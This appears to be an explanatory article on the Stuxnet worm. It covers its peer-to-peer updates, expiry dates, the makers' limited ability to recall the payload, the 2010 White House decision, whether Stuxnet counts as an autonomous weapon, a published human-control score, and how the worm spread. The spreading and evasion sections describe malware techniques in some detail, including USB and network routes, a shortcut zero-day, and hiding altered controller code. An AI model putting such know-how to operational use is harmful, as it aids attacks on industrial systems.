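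Liam O Murchu of Symantec, quoted in Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Updates Through P2P Communications* (2010), said that the makers knew they might lose their servers and built the peer-to-peer update feature to prepare for that. Symantec later judged it a poor substitute for a server, because the method generally works only within a local network. It concluded that the makers more likely wanted to reach computers that had no internet access but shared a network with one that did. This explanation fits the design better, but O Murchu was right that losing the servers would not end all updating, since someone could always bring a new version to a network by hand.

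### Why every copy carried the whole attack

Malware often arrives in two steps. A small program infects a computer and sends information back to the attackers, who then send the harmful part only to the computers they choose. This lets them examine a computer before deciding whether to attack it.

According to Symantec, Stuxnet's makers put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm itself because the engineering computer was unlikely to have an internet connection. This explanation is part of a speculative attack scenario based on the worm's features, but it is hard to think of a better one.

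Copies of Stuxnet on office computers around the world carried the same sabotage code as any copy at Natanz. The malware didn't need its makers' permission to attack, so it would go ahead even if their servers stopped responding.

### Losing the servers in the summer of 2010

The Belarusian antivirus company reported the worm on 17 June 2010. A month later, Symantec identified the two domains and redirected their traffic away from the makers' servers, as described in its *W32.Stuxnet Network Information*. In the next 72 hours, infected computers tried to make contact from nearly 14,000 internet addresses. The number of infected computers was higher, because all the machines in an office often share one address.

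Unless there were other servers that nobody has found, the makers lost online contact with Stuxnet in July, when others took control of the servers' domains. Langner dates the loss of control to August, when Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked connections to the servers. Symantec noticed the likely effect of this block on 22 August, when Iran stopped reporting new infections. By then others had controlled the domains for about a month, so the block cut off the researchers' view of infections in Iran.

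Stuxnet's makers therefore had about a month, from mid-June to mid-July, when the worm was public and they could still send code to the infected computers that called in. The White House must have discussed what to do at roughly the same time.

### Stopping new infections

Stopping or removing copies of Stuxnet after launch involved four tasks: preventing new infections, removing the worm from Windows computers, removing the payload from controllers, and reaching copies behind the air gap. The makers had prepared for the first by writing expiry dates into the code.

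| Function | Last date or cut-off |
|---|---|
| Version 0.5: contact with its servers | 11 January 2009 |
| Version 0.5: spreading | 4 July 2009 |
| Later versions: spreading through a flaw in Windows' printing service | 1 June 2011 |
| Later versions: installing on a new computer, copying to USB sticks | 24 June 2012 |
| Later versions: spreading through a flaw in Windows' file-sharing service | 1 January 2030 |
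| Attacking a controller that already has the payload | None that analysts have described |

The worm's installer checked twice whether the June 2012 date had passed and quit if it had, whatever route the copy had taken to the computer. An old copy might still have tried to use the file-sharing flaw in 2013, but the new copy would have failed to install, so the 2030 date is much less alarming than it looks. News reports about the June 2012 date mostly concerned USB sticks. Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012), for instance, quotes O Murchu's explanation that the code would still run but would no longer copy itself to them.

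All these checks used the clock of the computer they ran on. On a machine whose clock was several years behind, as sometimes happens in industrial plants, the worm could have kept spreading after June 2012.

O Murchu called the switch very unusual in finished malware. Malware writers sometimes use one while testing, to keep a program from spreading and drawing attention. *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, published on Securelist, the research site of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, infers that the makers expected to have updated the worm by June 2011 and to have retired or replaced it by June 2012. The version dates support this. The makers compiled version 1.001 on 22 June 2009, twelve days before version 0.5 was due to stop spreading. The new expiry date was three years and two days after that compilation, so they seem to have given the later versions a service life of three years.

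Stuxnet's expiry date was a crude form of recall. Unlike the servers, it needed no contact with the worm, so it also worked on isolated networks. It was the only limit the makers could impose on every copy. However, they had to choose the date before they knew how far the worm would spread, and it fell two years after the worm's discovery.

The makers could have brought the stop date forward by changing a setting in a new version. Another setting determined whether the worm infected a USB stick or cleaned it. A new version with an earlier stop date, set to clean USB sticks, would have passed from copy to copy like any other update and stopped the spread as it went. It would have missed any computer that was neither online nor in touch with an updated one. There is no evidence that the makers tried this. The only change to a stop date that Symantec reports was in the April 2010 version, which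 moved the end of USB spreading to a later date.

People other than its makers did most to stop the worm. Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist, told TechNewsWorld (2012) that Stuxnet was "pretty much dead as a spreading worm" a month after its discovery, because antivirus companies had quickly learned to detect it. The worm depended on staying hidden, so it had little defence once they knew what to look for.

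### Removing the worm from Windows computers

Stuxnet's expiry date in June 2012 did not remove it from infected machines. SecurityWeek's *Stuxnet Still Present in Some Organizations* (2015) reports that Kleissner & Associates, a Czech firm, acquired two of the worm's server domains and counted at least 153 infected machines connecting to them in 2013 and 2014. Nearly half were in Iran, and six had software for developing industrial control systems. The count included only machines that could get online, so the true number of infections was probably higher.

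The worm contained a removal routine. According to Symantec, it deleted the replacement for Siemens' communication file, two drivers, the main program, a data file and the configuration file. Version 0.5 also had an uninstall routine. The published analyses do not describe what would have triggered either routine, or any condition under which a copy removed itself from a computer because it had reached the wrong place.

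Bruce Schneier, an American security specialist, asked why Stuxnet did not erase itself when it found that it was outside the target network. It probably had to pass through other computers to reach the right one. For example, an engineer might carry a USB stick into the plant from a contractor's office computer that has no centrifuges attached. If copies had deleted themselves whenever the equipment check failed, the worm would rarely have got far. The makers could still have programmed copies to delete themselves after some months, which would have left time to spread, but they did not do this for Windows computers.

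While Stuxnet's makers controlled its servers, they could probably have started the removal routine remotely, because they could send any program to an infected computer the next time it contacted a server. Passing removal from copy to copy would have been harder, because a copy that deletes itself can no longer update others. The makers would have needed a version that stayed long enough to spread before removing itself.

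Even then the clean-up would have been incomplete, because the list of deleted files does not include infected project files or copies on USB sticks, and either could have infected the computer again. The installer did skip any computer with a certain marker in its Windows settings. Symantec could not say for certain what the marker was for, but the makers could have set it on each machine they cleaned. To do all this, they would have had to write and test a dedicated clean-up program and release it within about a month of discovery.

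The loss of the servers also meant that someone else could control the worm. Kleissner & Associates, a small security company, said that owning the domains let it control the machines that were still infected, and warned that a capable intelligence service could take them over and cause considerable damage. The original makers could no longer control these copies or even remove them.

### Removing the payload from controllers

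Cleaning a Windows computer did not clean a controller that the worm had already infected. The controller held only the payload, which could not contact a server, fetch an update or spread. Analysts found no expiry date in the payload. Byres said that after June 2012 Stuxnet was "more like neutered, rather than dead", because it would continue its destructive work on any controllers it had infected.

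Remotely removing only the Windows part could have exposed the operation without stopping it, because that part also hid the payload. If an engineer used an infected computer to inspect the controller's program, the worm showed a clean version. With the worm gone, the engineer would have seen the foreign code, while the controller went on counting towards its next attack.

Langner found no logic in the malware for disabling the code on infected controllers, so he argued that the makers could not call off the attack. In his view, the only remedy was to reload every controller with legitimate code, which the makers could not do from outside. Someone at the plant would have had to do it from a clean computer, because an infected one would have put the payload back as it loaded the new program. According to Langner, engineers could easily check their computers for infection by searching for one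 particular file name.

Symantec says the worm may disinfect a controller if someone uses an infected computer to delete one of the blocks that describe the controller's hardware, but does not explain why. Perhaps the makers wanted the payload removed if the configuration it depended on was gone. They could not use this to order a clean-up, because an engineer on site had to delete the block. But it does suggest that the worm had some code for removing the payload from a controller.

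As Langner says, the worm they released had no function its makers could use to restore a controller's original program. But they could probably have written a version that did. The worm already kept a copy of the controller routine it replaced, and it could strip its own code out of a program to show engineers a clean one. It could also write to any controller connected to the computer. The new version would have had to restore the program without disturbing a running cascade, and its makers would have needed to test it as carefully as the attack.

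### Reaching copies behind the air gap

A clean-up version would have had to enter Natanz the way the attack did, on a device that someone carried in. The makers could have given it to the same contractors, or infected the same companies and waited. In the logs that Symantec studied, the time from compiling a version to its first infection ranged from 12 hours to 28 days, with a median of 26 days. Those first infections were on computers at outside organisations, and we don't know how long a version then took to reach the plant, if it did.

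Once inside a network, a new version of Stuxnet could have updated the other copies there, and a project file might have carried it to engineering computers that were not connected to the network. It could then have reached an infected controller only when an engineer connected one of those computers to it. Controllers are meant to run for long periods without being reprogrammed, so for some this could have taken months.

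Meanwhile the payload would have kept running on its own schedule, and its next attack could have been only days away. It might easily have attacked before the makers could stop it, and they would not have known, because computers behind the air gap could not report to them whether they were infected or clean.

The only way likely to recall the payload quickly was to disclose how to find and remove it, which required Iran's help. Langner mentions, as a joke, a friendly phone call to Natanz or Tehran. The call would have told Iran's engineers what to look for and how to reload their controllers, but it would also have meant admitting to the sabotage. The makers could have passed the same information anonymously to Siemens or an antivirus company, at some risk of revealing what they knew about the plant.

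### "Should we shut this thing down?"

According to Sanger, President Obama put this question to his advisers in the White House Situation Room in the summer of 2010, within days of the worm's "escape". Vice President Joe Biden and the CIA director, Leon Panetta, were there. The president feared that the code could do damage outside the plant, and his advisers gave hedged answers. They could not tell him how well Iran understood the code, but they had evidence that it was still disrupting Natanz. He decided to continue the attacks.

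In 2013, Langner rejected the claim that the president had decided to continue the attack, because he believed the attackers "simply lacked the technical capability to call the attack off". At most they could have stopped injecting new attack routines.

The two accounts disagree less than they appear to, because they concern different things. In Sanger's article "this thing" seems to mean the whole programme, and the advisers discussed whether Iran's growing knowledge of the code had ruined it. The president could stop the programme by halting development of new versions and telling the people delivering them to stand down. Langner is writing about the code already at the plant, and he is largely right about that, because no order given in Washington that day could have stopped an infected controller from attacking the following week.

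If the president had decided to stop the operation at the end of June 2010, the agencies would have stopped sending new versions. In the two or three weeks before they lost the servers, they might also have removed the worm from some of the computers that contacted those servers. Copies on isolated networks would have kept spreading until somebody found them or until June 2012. Any infected controllers at Natanz would have continued the attack until Iranian engineers reloaded them, so the decision might have made little difference to the plant in the first weeks.

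Sanger's article describes advice to the president about secrecy and about how well the worm was working, but it does not mention anyone telling him whether they could withdraw the copies already released. Officials may well have discussed this with him and not told Sanger. If they did not discuss it, Obama was considering a much narrower option than his question implied.

Sanger writes that a newer version hit Natanz in the weeks after the meeting, followed by another. If so, the makers still had a way into the plant after the worm had become public, and could have tried to use it to deliver a clean-up version. This would weaken Langner's claim that they had no technical means of stopping the attack, though a clean-up would have been slow and uncertain.

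Some evidence supports Sanger on this point. The latest version anyone has recovered dates from April 2010, before Stuxnet was discovered. But on 17 July the Slovak antivirus company ESET identified a new Stuxnet driver, signed with a different stolen certificate. Symantec thinks the driver probably belonged to a fourth version that nobody has found. The driver does not show that this version reached Natanz.

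Sanger's timing is less convincing. He writes in one place that another version brought down almost 1,000 centrifuges "within a week" of the president's decision, and in another that this happened a few weeks after the worm was detected around the world. A controller newly infected with any known version of the speed attack had to wait almost 13 days before attacking, unless another controller in its group had already finished counting. An attack within a week is therefore more likely to have come from code that was in place before the meeting and would have attacked whatever the president decided.

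## Whether Stuxnet was an autonomous weapon

Once the payload was on a controller at Natanz, it could attack without anyone's approval, and its makers had no quick way to stop an attack. Some writers therefore call Stuxnet an autonomous weapon. The obvious reply is that people had made all the important choices before they released it. The disagreement is partly about how the code worked, but much of it is about what "autonomous" means.

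### Remote, automatic and autonomous

A person controls a remotely operated weapon throughout an attack. The crew of a Predator drone, for example, watch the target on a screen and fire the missile. An automatic device gives a fixed response whenever a set condition occurs, as a smoke alarm does. An autonomous device makes more of the choices itself, such as which of several objects to act on, but there is no agreed line between automatic and autonomous devices.

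Autonomous weapons are usually defined by their ability to choose targets. According to Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, such a weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without specific human authorisation. Leys's example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. It is physically much like a Predator drone, but nobody tells it which radar to hit.

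Writers disagree about what counts as selecting a target. Leys quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose definition covers weapons that select targets using gathered information and "preprogrammed constraints". Stuxnet fits that definition well, since it read a controller's configuration and compared it with a fixed list. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Vignard expects machine learning to separate autonomous weapons from automated ones. Stuxnet did not use machine learning, so by that standard it was automated. But the Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, would probably fail the same test, although it is a standard example of an autonomous weapon. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still found that the term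 "has no settled meaning".

### The Pentagon's exemption for cyber operations

The US Defense Department has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, more than two years after the discovery of Stuxnet. The original directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". Its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the exclusion. A new Stuxnet would therefore fall outside the directive, however autonomous it was.

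Vignard reports that people familiar with the drafting told UNIDIR the department excluded autonomous cyber weapons for pragmatic reasons. The department urgently needed a policy on robotic systems, and working through the special problems of cyber operations would have delayed that policy. The exclusion does not mean that the department thinks cyber weapons cannot be autonomous, since it would then have had no need to exclude autonomous ones.

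A White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

### Healey's argument

Jason Healey, who ran the cyber programme at another Washington think tank, made the case for the label soon after the first directive came out. He set it out in the Atlantic Council's *Stuxnet and the Dawn of Algorithmic Warfare*. His argument has three premises:

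1. Stuxnet was a weapon, because it caused physical destruction.
2. It attacked with no human in the loop. An algorithm decided whether to strike, and no person had to confirm the decision.
3. Militaries had already built weapons that could engage targets on their own, but had chosen not to switch that ability on.

He concludes that Stuxnet "appears to be the first autonomous weapon".

The first premise, that Stuxnet was a weapon, is hard to dispute. It is uncertain how many centrifuges the code destroyed, but its makers plainly meant it to destroy them, and a weapon does not have to succeed to count as one. It was unusual in having no warhead, because the force came from Iran's own motors and gas. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, argues that AI-enabled software which selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The same reasoning would cover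 a worm that makes a plant's machinery destroy itself.

The second premise also fits the code, since neither attack waited for anyone's approval.

Healey's third premise is wrong, so Stuxnet was not the first autonomous weapon. In the 1980s the US Navy briefly deployed an anti-ship missile that could hunt and attack ships on its own, according to *Forget Killer Robots*, an article in the science magazine Undark. The Harpy followed about a decade later. Stuxnet may have been the first autonomous weapon made entirely of software, but governments keep such programs secret, so nobody outside them can be sure.

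Healey also gives three reasons why the makers could safely leave a human out of the loop, though these concern whether the code could be trusted, not whether it was autonomous. The first is that the makers had tested Stuxnet extensively and that its target criteria fitted only Iran's nuclear facilities. The claim about the criteria is nearly true of the valve attack but less so of the speed attack, whose fingerprint was not specific to any plant. The second is that Stuxnet worked in a closed network and the makers had no reason to expect it to escape. That may have seemed reasonable for version 0.5, but not for the later versions, which spread by themselves. The third, that Stuxnet would deactivate itself if its makers lost contact, is mistaken, because its expiry dates limited only its spread and did not stop its attacks.

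Healey also misread the directive as allowing autonomous weapons only for non-lethal, non-kinetic force, with a trained operator making any decision that might harm people. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects this common mistake, explaining that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in it. Under the 2023 text, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Healey was right, however, that cyber operations are exempt.

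### Had people already chosen the target?

The main objection to Healey is that Stuxnet's makers had chosen Natanz, its centrifuges and the way to break them before releasing it. The code only checked whether the equipment it found matched their description of the target.

The directive's category for weapons of this sort is "semi-autonomous", which covers weapons meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon can identify, track and rank those targets, and even decide when to fire. But a target group must be discrete, such as a particular flotilla of enemy ships, rather than a general class, such as a model of tank.

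The Department of Defense wrote these definitions for physical weapons, but they apply differently to different versions of Stuxnet. The valve attack in version 0.5 looked for modules named A21 to A28 in a plant with a distinctive layout, which comes close to specifying a discrete group. The speed attack looked only for a type of installation, which is more like specifying a model of tank.

The way each version was delivered supports the same conclusion. Under the directive, a missile that locks on after launch can still be semi-autonomous if its users employ tactics that make it likely that only the targets they selected will be in view when its seeker switches on. Version 0.5 roughly meets this condition, because somebody had to carry it to the right computer. The 2009 and 2010 versions do not, because they ran their check wherever they spread. By the directive's wording, version 0.5 was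 probably semi-autonomous and the later versions autonomous, even though the later attack was simpler.

This result is uncertain because the directive does not specify how narrowly an operator must define a target group. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one. Natanz raises a similar problem because Iran was still expanding the plant. Published descriptions mention only three of the eight module names that version 0.5 accepted. If Iran had started up one of the other modules, the code could have attacked cascades that did not exist when its makers chose the target.

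### A land mine, a homing missile and a thermostat

Healey's test for an autonomous weapon is whether an algorithm, instead of a person, pulls the trigger. A land mine passes if a pressure plate counts as a very simple algorithm, since nobody approves the explosion. If that is enough for autonomy, autonomous weapons are much older than computers, and calling Stuxnet autonomous does little to distinguish it from them.

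Stuxnet's careful checking of its target did not put a person in charge of the attack, though its defenders might say the checking sets it apart from a mine, which will kill a farmer as readily as a soldier. A mine that explodes only under a vehicle of more than 40 tonnes will spare the farmer, but still nobody approves the explosion. A mine also stays where somebody put it, so people choose the place even if they do not choose the victim. Stuxnet's makers gave up some of that control when they released a worm that travelled.

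The objection fits a homing missile better. A pilot picks out an aircraft and fires, and the missile steers itself to that aircraft. An algorithm controls the last stage, but few people would say that the missile chose whom to attack. The missile also hits within seconds or minutes of the pilot's decision. Stuxnet took much longer: the median delay before a version's first infection and the 13-day count on the controller add up to more than five weeks, not counting the time the worm took to reach the plant. Conditions in Iran could change a good deal in that time, and the makers could not use the worm to confirm that their choice still made sense.

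A weapon that matches targets to a description written by people can still be autonomous. Otherwise no programmed weapon could be, including the Harpy, which compares what it senses with a description of a radar signal. A thermostat also compares readings with a setting, switching the heating on when the room falls below 18°C, and nobody minds calling it automatic. But its owner knows which boiler it will switch on. The people who launch a Harpy do not know which radar it will hit, and the people who released Stuxnet did not know which controllers it would reach.

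### Four decisions

Healey and his critics are easier to reconcile if the attack is split into four decisions: which enemy to attack, which machines to attack, when to attack them, and how to conduct the campaign as a whole.

People decided that Stuxnet would attack Iran's enrichment programme. If the usual attribution is right, they were American and Israeli officials acting for political reasons that appear nowhere in the code. Stuxnet had no means of assessing whether another country's programme was a greater threat. Even if it had damaged a factory by mistake, it would still have been following its makers' description of the target.

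The code played a much larger part in finding the machines. Its makers described what they wanted to hit, and the later versions searched for it as they spread. Version 0.5 had less searching to do, but it chose which cascades to attack. At this level, calling Stuxnet an autonomous weapon is justified, especially for the later versions, because nobody had to know or approve which controllers it would attack.

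Timing is a weaker case for autonomy. The code determined the day and hour of an attack by counting readings or waiting for the gas flow to settle, much the same as a thermostat with a long delay would. It could not judge whether a given week was a good time to attack. The directive also lists the timing of fire among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform.

Humans directed almost all of the campaign. When the makers switched from attacking valves to attacking rotor speeds, they wrote new code. An autonomous campaign would have needed software that could detect that the valve attack was falling short and devise another method. In the campaign as a whole, Stuxnet's only autonomous role was to repeat its attacks without further human approval for as long as it stayed on a controller.

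It is therefore fair to call Stuxnet an autonomous weapon in a narrow sense. It found its target machines by itself and attacked them on a schedule set by its makers' rules. Without that qualification, the label suggests more independence, because people usually associate it with systems that can form plans.

### Worms, robots and the two debates at the UN

Paul Scharre, whom Leys identifies as a key author of the Pentagon's policy, applies a looser standard to software. He told Undark that cyber systems "have been autonomous since the first computer worm copied itself" and spread. He also thought autonomy in cyberspace was harder to grapple with than autonomy in physical weapons, and "also more urgent". These views are surprising from someone who helped write a policy that excludes cyberspace, but they fit UNIDIR's account of why the drafters excluded it.

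Scharre's point concerns only how Stuxnet spread. Ordinary worms also move to new computers without instructions, so autonomy in that sense is common. Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory told Undark that much existing malware is "quite autonomous, although not quite intelligent". Most of it, however, does the same thing to every computer it can infect. Stuxnet spread widely but sabotaged only the few machines it recognized as targets, which is a second kind of autonomy.

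UNIDIR's paper comparing cyber operations and physical weapons treats them as closely related. Vignard points out that computer code makes physical weapons more autonomous. The software used in both is hard to test and verify, and states are unlikely to let inspectors read it. The paper also warns against assuming that cyber operations cannot be lethal, because Stuxnet showed that they can have physical effects. The International Committee of the Red Cross's working definition of autonomous weapons covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and would not automatically exclude cyber operations.

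Vignard asks whether operators could remotely repair, recall or safely shut down a physical autonomous weapon if someone found a security flaw in it during a long deployment with little communication. The same question applies to Stuxnet. Its makers had only partial solutions, and none worked reliably on an infected controller.

Even so, Vignard argues that the United Nations should keep its talks on autonomous weapons separate from those on cyber security. Cyber operations raise questions that robots do not, such as what "territory" and "armed attack" mean when the attack consists of code. Separation already had a drawback in 2017. Diplomats discussing physical weapons spent much of their time on "meaningful human control", the idea that people should keep real authority over the use of force, but the closed expert groups on cyber security did not discuss it at all.

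### A score for human control

In October 2026, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, tried to measure meaningful human control over state cyber operations. On their scale from 0 to 1, Stuxnet scores 0.44, the second-highest of eleven real operations. The score is a weighted average of five components:

- **Understand:** how thoroughly the state had worked out the system's behaviour before using it.
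- **Predict:** how far it could list the targets in advance.
- **Override:** whether it could abort. A system with no way to abort scores 0, and one that depends on a channel that may be unavailable scores 0.5.
- **Time:** how long it had between seeing an action and the action becoming irreversible.
- **Audit:** whether a record of each action survives and an outside body can review it.

The table recomputes the score. Its last two columns are illustrative alternatives that apply the same criteria to what is publicly known about Stuxnet.

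| Component | Published score | Weight | Score × weight | Harsh scoring | Generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.1500 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Predict | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.1375 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Override | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.0870 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Time | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.0350 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Audit | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0300 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| **Weighted total** | | **1.00** | **0.4395** | **0.20** | **0.64** |

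The weights make little difference to the total score. With equal weights it would be 0.42. Raising the weight on Override from 0.15 to 0.45, with the others adjusted in proportion, would lower it from 0.47 to 0.41. No set of weights could take it below 0.29 or above 0.60, the lowest and highest of the five component scores.

The component scores matter much more. A generous scorer could note that the makers tested the attack on real centrifuges, aimed at a single plant and could send new code to copies that were online. A harsh scorer could note that they apparently never tested how the worm would spread, could not list the controllers it would reach and could not abort an attack on one. The makers also received no signal from the worm when an attack began, and the surviving logs record only infections. Both readings are defensible; the generous one gives 0.64 and the harsh one 0.20.

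Nayak and colleagues describe their weights and scores as illustrative. They write only two short sentences about Stuxnet and do not explain its individual scores. Some of their other scores are puzzling. They give NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017, the same 0.29 for Override as Stuxnet, although they note that NotPetya had no built-in way to abort.

As a check, three instances of an AI language model scored every case from the written criteria and one-line summaries. The three agreed closely, but their scores for all eleven operations were lower than the paper's. Their highest score for any of the eleven was 0.37, so Stuxnet's was at most that. The close agreement suggests that the criteria are clear, but three copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

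To decide whether a score is good enough, the paper sets a bar that rises with the chance that a target is civilian. If that chance is *p*, the bar is:

0.7 × *p* + 0.3 × (1 − 1/15)

The 15 is an assumed minimum ratio of military advantage to harm, which no court has adopted. When *p* is 0.85, the required score is 0.875, about twice Stuxnet's. Stuxnet's total would be high enough only if *p* were below about 0.23. But the paper also sets a minimum for each component, and for Override it is 0.93 whatever the target. Stuxnet falls short of that even on the generous scoring because it had no reliable way to abort, so it fails regardless of its total.

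These numbers are not evidence that Stuxnet was autonomous, because the paper scores only systems that it already assumes select their own targets and choose their own actions without real-time human approval. Stuxnet fits the first half of that definition better than the second. It located its target controllers itself, but its makers had fixed what it would do to them, apart from small adjustments to suit local equipment.

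## How it spread beyond its intended targets

Stuxnet could reach its target controllers only by copying itself through other people's computers, and it infected far more of them than the attack needed. By the end of September 2010, researchers had counted about 100,000 infected computers. Officials told Sanger that a programming error had let the worm out of Natanz. But each copy kept a record of the computers it had passed through, and these records suggest a different route and make such an error an unlikely explanation.

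### Sticks, networks and project files

McDonald and colleagues found that version 0.5 moved between computers only inside project files. Siemens' engineering software keeps the programs and settings for a plant's controllers in a project folder, which engineers often pass to colleagues and contractors. Most office computers did not have the Siemens software, so version 0.5 could not spread through them.

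The June 2009 version could infect ordinary Windows computers through Autorun, a feature that can start a program when someone plugs in a USB stick. iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*, which draws on an interview with Kevin Hogan of Symantec, describes this version as not "viral enough".

In March 2010 the makers replaced Autorun with a zero-day, a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed, in how Windows displays shortcuts. The worm now started when a user simply viewed the contents of an infected USB stick. Inside an organisation, it could also spread over the local network. Symantec describes routes through shared folders, Windows' printing and file-sharing services, and the database behind Siemens' display software. The 2009 version had fewer ways to spread than the 2010 versions.

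The later versions still infected project files too, but they ignored the software's sample projects and projects that nobody had used for three and a half years, neither of which was likely to lead to a working plant.

Almost a year before anyone identified Stuxnet, one of its first victims noticed that it spread by flash drive. Hot Air's *An unprecedented look at Stuxnet, the world's first digital weapon* (2014) tells the story, reproducing part of the journalist Kim Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day*. On 22 July 2009, an engineer at the Iranian company Neda wrote on a Siemens user forum that all his company's PCs were showing the same error in a Siemens file. The error appeared on a clean computer when he moved files to it with a flash drive, but not when he used a CD or DVD, and he suspected a virus.

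### Built-in limits

The makers put several limits on how the worm spread, besides the expiry date:

- **No random internet addresses.** Many worms try internet addresses at random until they find a vulnerable computer. Langner found that Stuxnet never did this. It spread only between computers that shared a network or exchanged files on sticks.
- **Three infections per stick.** Once a stick had infected three computers, the worm deleted its files from it.
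- **A 21-day window.** An infected computer copied the worm to sticks only while its infection was less than 21 days old.
- **A do-not-infect marker.** The worm's installer quit if it found a particular number in the computer's Windows settings.

Accounts of the 21-day window differ. Computerworld's October 2010 article *Why did Stuxnet worm spread* describes the window as a limit on how long the worm would spread to other machines on a network. Symantec's fuller analysis lists it only among the conditions for copying the worm to a USB stick. If Symantec is right, an infected computer could keep infecting others over the network after the 21 days had passed.

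The marker could protect only computers on which somebody had set it. The makers could have used it to keep the worm off their own machines, but an office worker in another country would not have known to set it. The marker's number, 19790509, looks like a date. On 9 May 1979 Iran's new Islamic government executed Habib Elghanian, an Iranian Jew, and some readers have taken the number as a clue that Israel was involved. Symantec warned against this conclusion because the number might be random or the makers might have wanted to implicate somebody else.

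Other conditions did more to hide the worm than to limit its spread. For example, it copied itself only to USB sticks that already held at least three files, perhaps because new files would have stood out on an empty one. The worm did not run on 64-bit versions of Windows, so it could not infect some newer computers.

O Murchu of Symantec told Computerworld that the makers clearly "did not want Stuxnet to spread very far", and that he was puzzled that it had reached so many countries. The limits on its spread show that the makers wanted to restrain it, but these limits were weaker than they sound because none capped the total number of copies.

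### Why a limit of three did not limit the total

When a USB stick infected a computer, that computer could copy the worm to the next stick someone plugged in, and that stick could infect three more computers. In the illustration below, which uses invented figures, every infected computer passes the worm to one clean stick, and every stick infects three new computers before the worm deletes itself from the stick.

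| Round | Newly infected computers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 27 | 40 |
| 5 | 243 | 364 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 88,573 |

Even if each USB stick infects only three computers, ten rounds produce nearly 90,000 infections. The 21-day window does not prevent this if a clean stick is plugged into each newly infected computer within three weeks.

Real outbreaks grow more slowly, because many infected computers never have a suitable USB stick plugged in. The total depends on how many new infections each infected computer leads to on average. If only half of the computers pass the worm on, the average falls from 3 to 1.5, and ten rounds give about 170 infections. If only a third pass it on, the average is 1, and ten rounds give 11. The makers could set the limit for each stick, but they could not control how many sticks people shared or with whom.

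The illustration also leaves out the local network, where the limit of three did not apply. One infected laptop could spread the worm to many computers in an office, each of which could then infect more sticks. Symantec does not describe anything that would have stopped an infected computer, after some time had passed, from putting the worm back on a stick it had been deleted from.

### The first five victims

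Each copy of Stuxnet kept a log of every computer on its route, listing the computer's name and domain (the name an organisation gives to its internal network). A copy found on the twentieth computer in a chain held details of the previous nineteen. The 2010 versions also recorded network addresses.

Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* draws on 3,280 samples, including copies contributed by six other companies, among them Microsoft and Kaspersky. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran. These infections had ten starting points and spread across 1,800 domains.

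Symantec did not name the five, but Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified them after an analysis of more than 2,000 copies of the malware collected over two years. The dates below are Symantec's.

| Organisation, as Kaspersky identified it | Business | First infections |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | Automation for steel and power plants | 23 June 2009, 26 April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | 28 June 2009, 23 March 2010, 13 May 2010 |
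| Neda | Industrial automation | 7 July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | 19 July 2009 |
| Probably Kalaye Electric | Centrifuge development and manufacture | 11 May 2010, on three computers |

Kaspersky gives 7 July for Control-Gostar Jahed, the same day as for Neda. It identified the companies mainly from domain names, with varying certainty. "behpajooh" and "NEDA" left little doubt, but "KALA" could have meant either of two companies under sanctions. Kaspersky chose Kalaye Electric partly because a centrifuge maker was a suitable target, so its presence in the table is weak evidence that Stuxnet's makers were aiming at centrifuges.

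The other four companies are more informative, since they all worked on industrial control systems. *Stuxnet Worm Infected High-Profile Targets Before Hitting Iran Nukes* (Goodin, 2014) quotes Zetter's conclusion that the attackers probably chose them for their links to Natanz, as a "gateway" into the plant through infected employees. The attackers may also have wanted the companies' files. Foolad Technic would have had plans for many of Iran's largest industrial sites, according to Kaspersky, and the worm gathered information about Siemens projects. No published log shows which of the five, if any, carried the worm into Natanz.

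It is also unclear how the worm reached these companies. It infected a computer at Foolad Technic 12 hours after its makers compiled it, which Kaspersky thinks almost rules out a USB stick. That seems reasonable, although Symantec warns that time zones and badly set clocks could have distorted all these intervals. At the company thought to be Kalaye Electric, Symantec believes that someone put the same infected stick into three computers. If so, the stick reached its limit of three infections in just over five hours. Two of those infections were recorded 17 seconds apart, which is very quick for one stick unless the computers' clocks disagreed.

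### From Behpajooh to Russia and Belarus

The worldwide spread traces largely to one computer at Behpajooh, an automation company in Isfahan. The March 2010 version infected it on 23 March. The computer's network address changed six days later, so Kaspersky suspected it was a laptop that joined the company network only occasionally.

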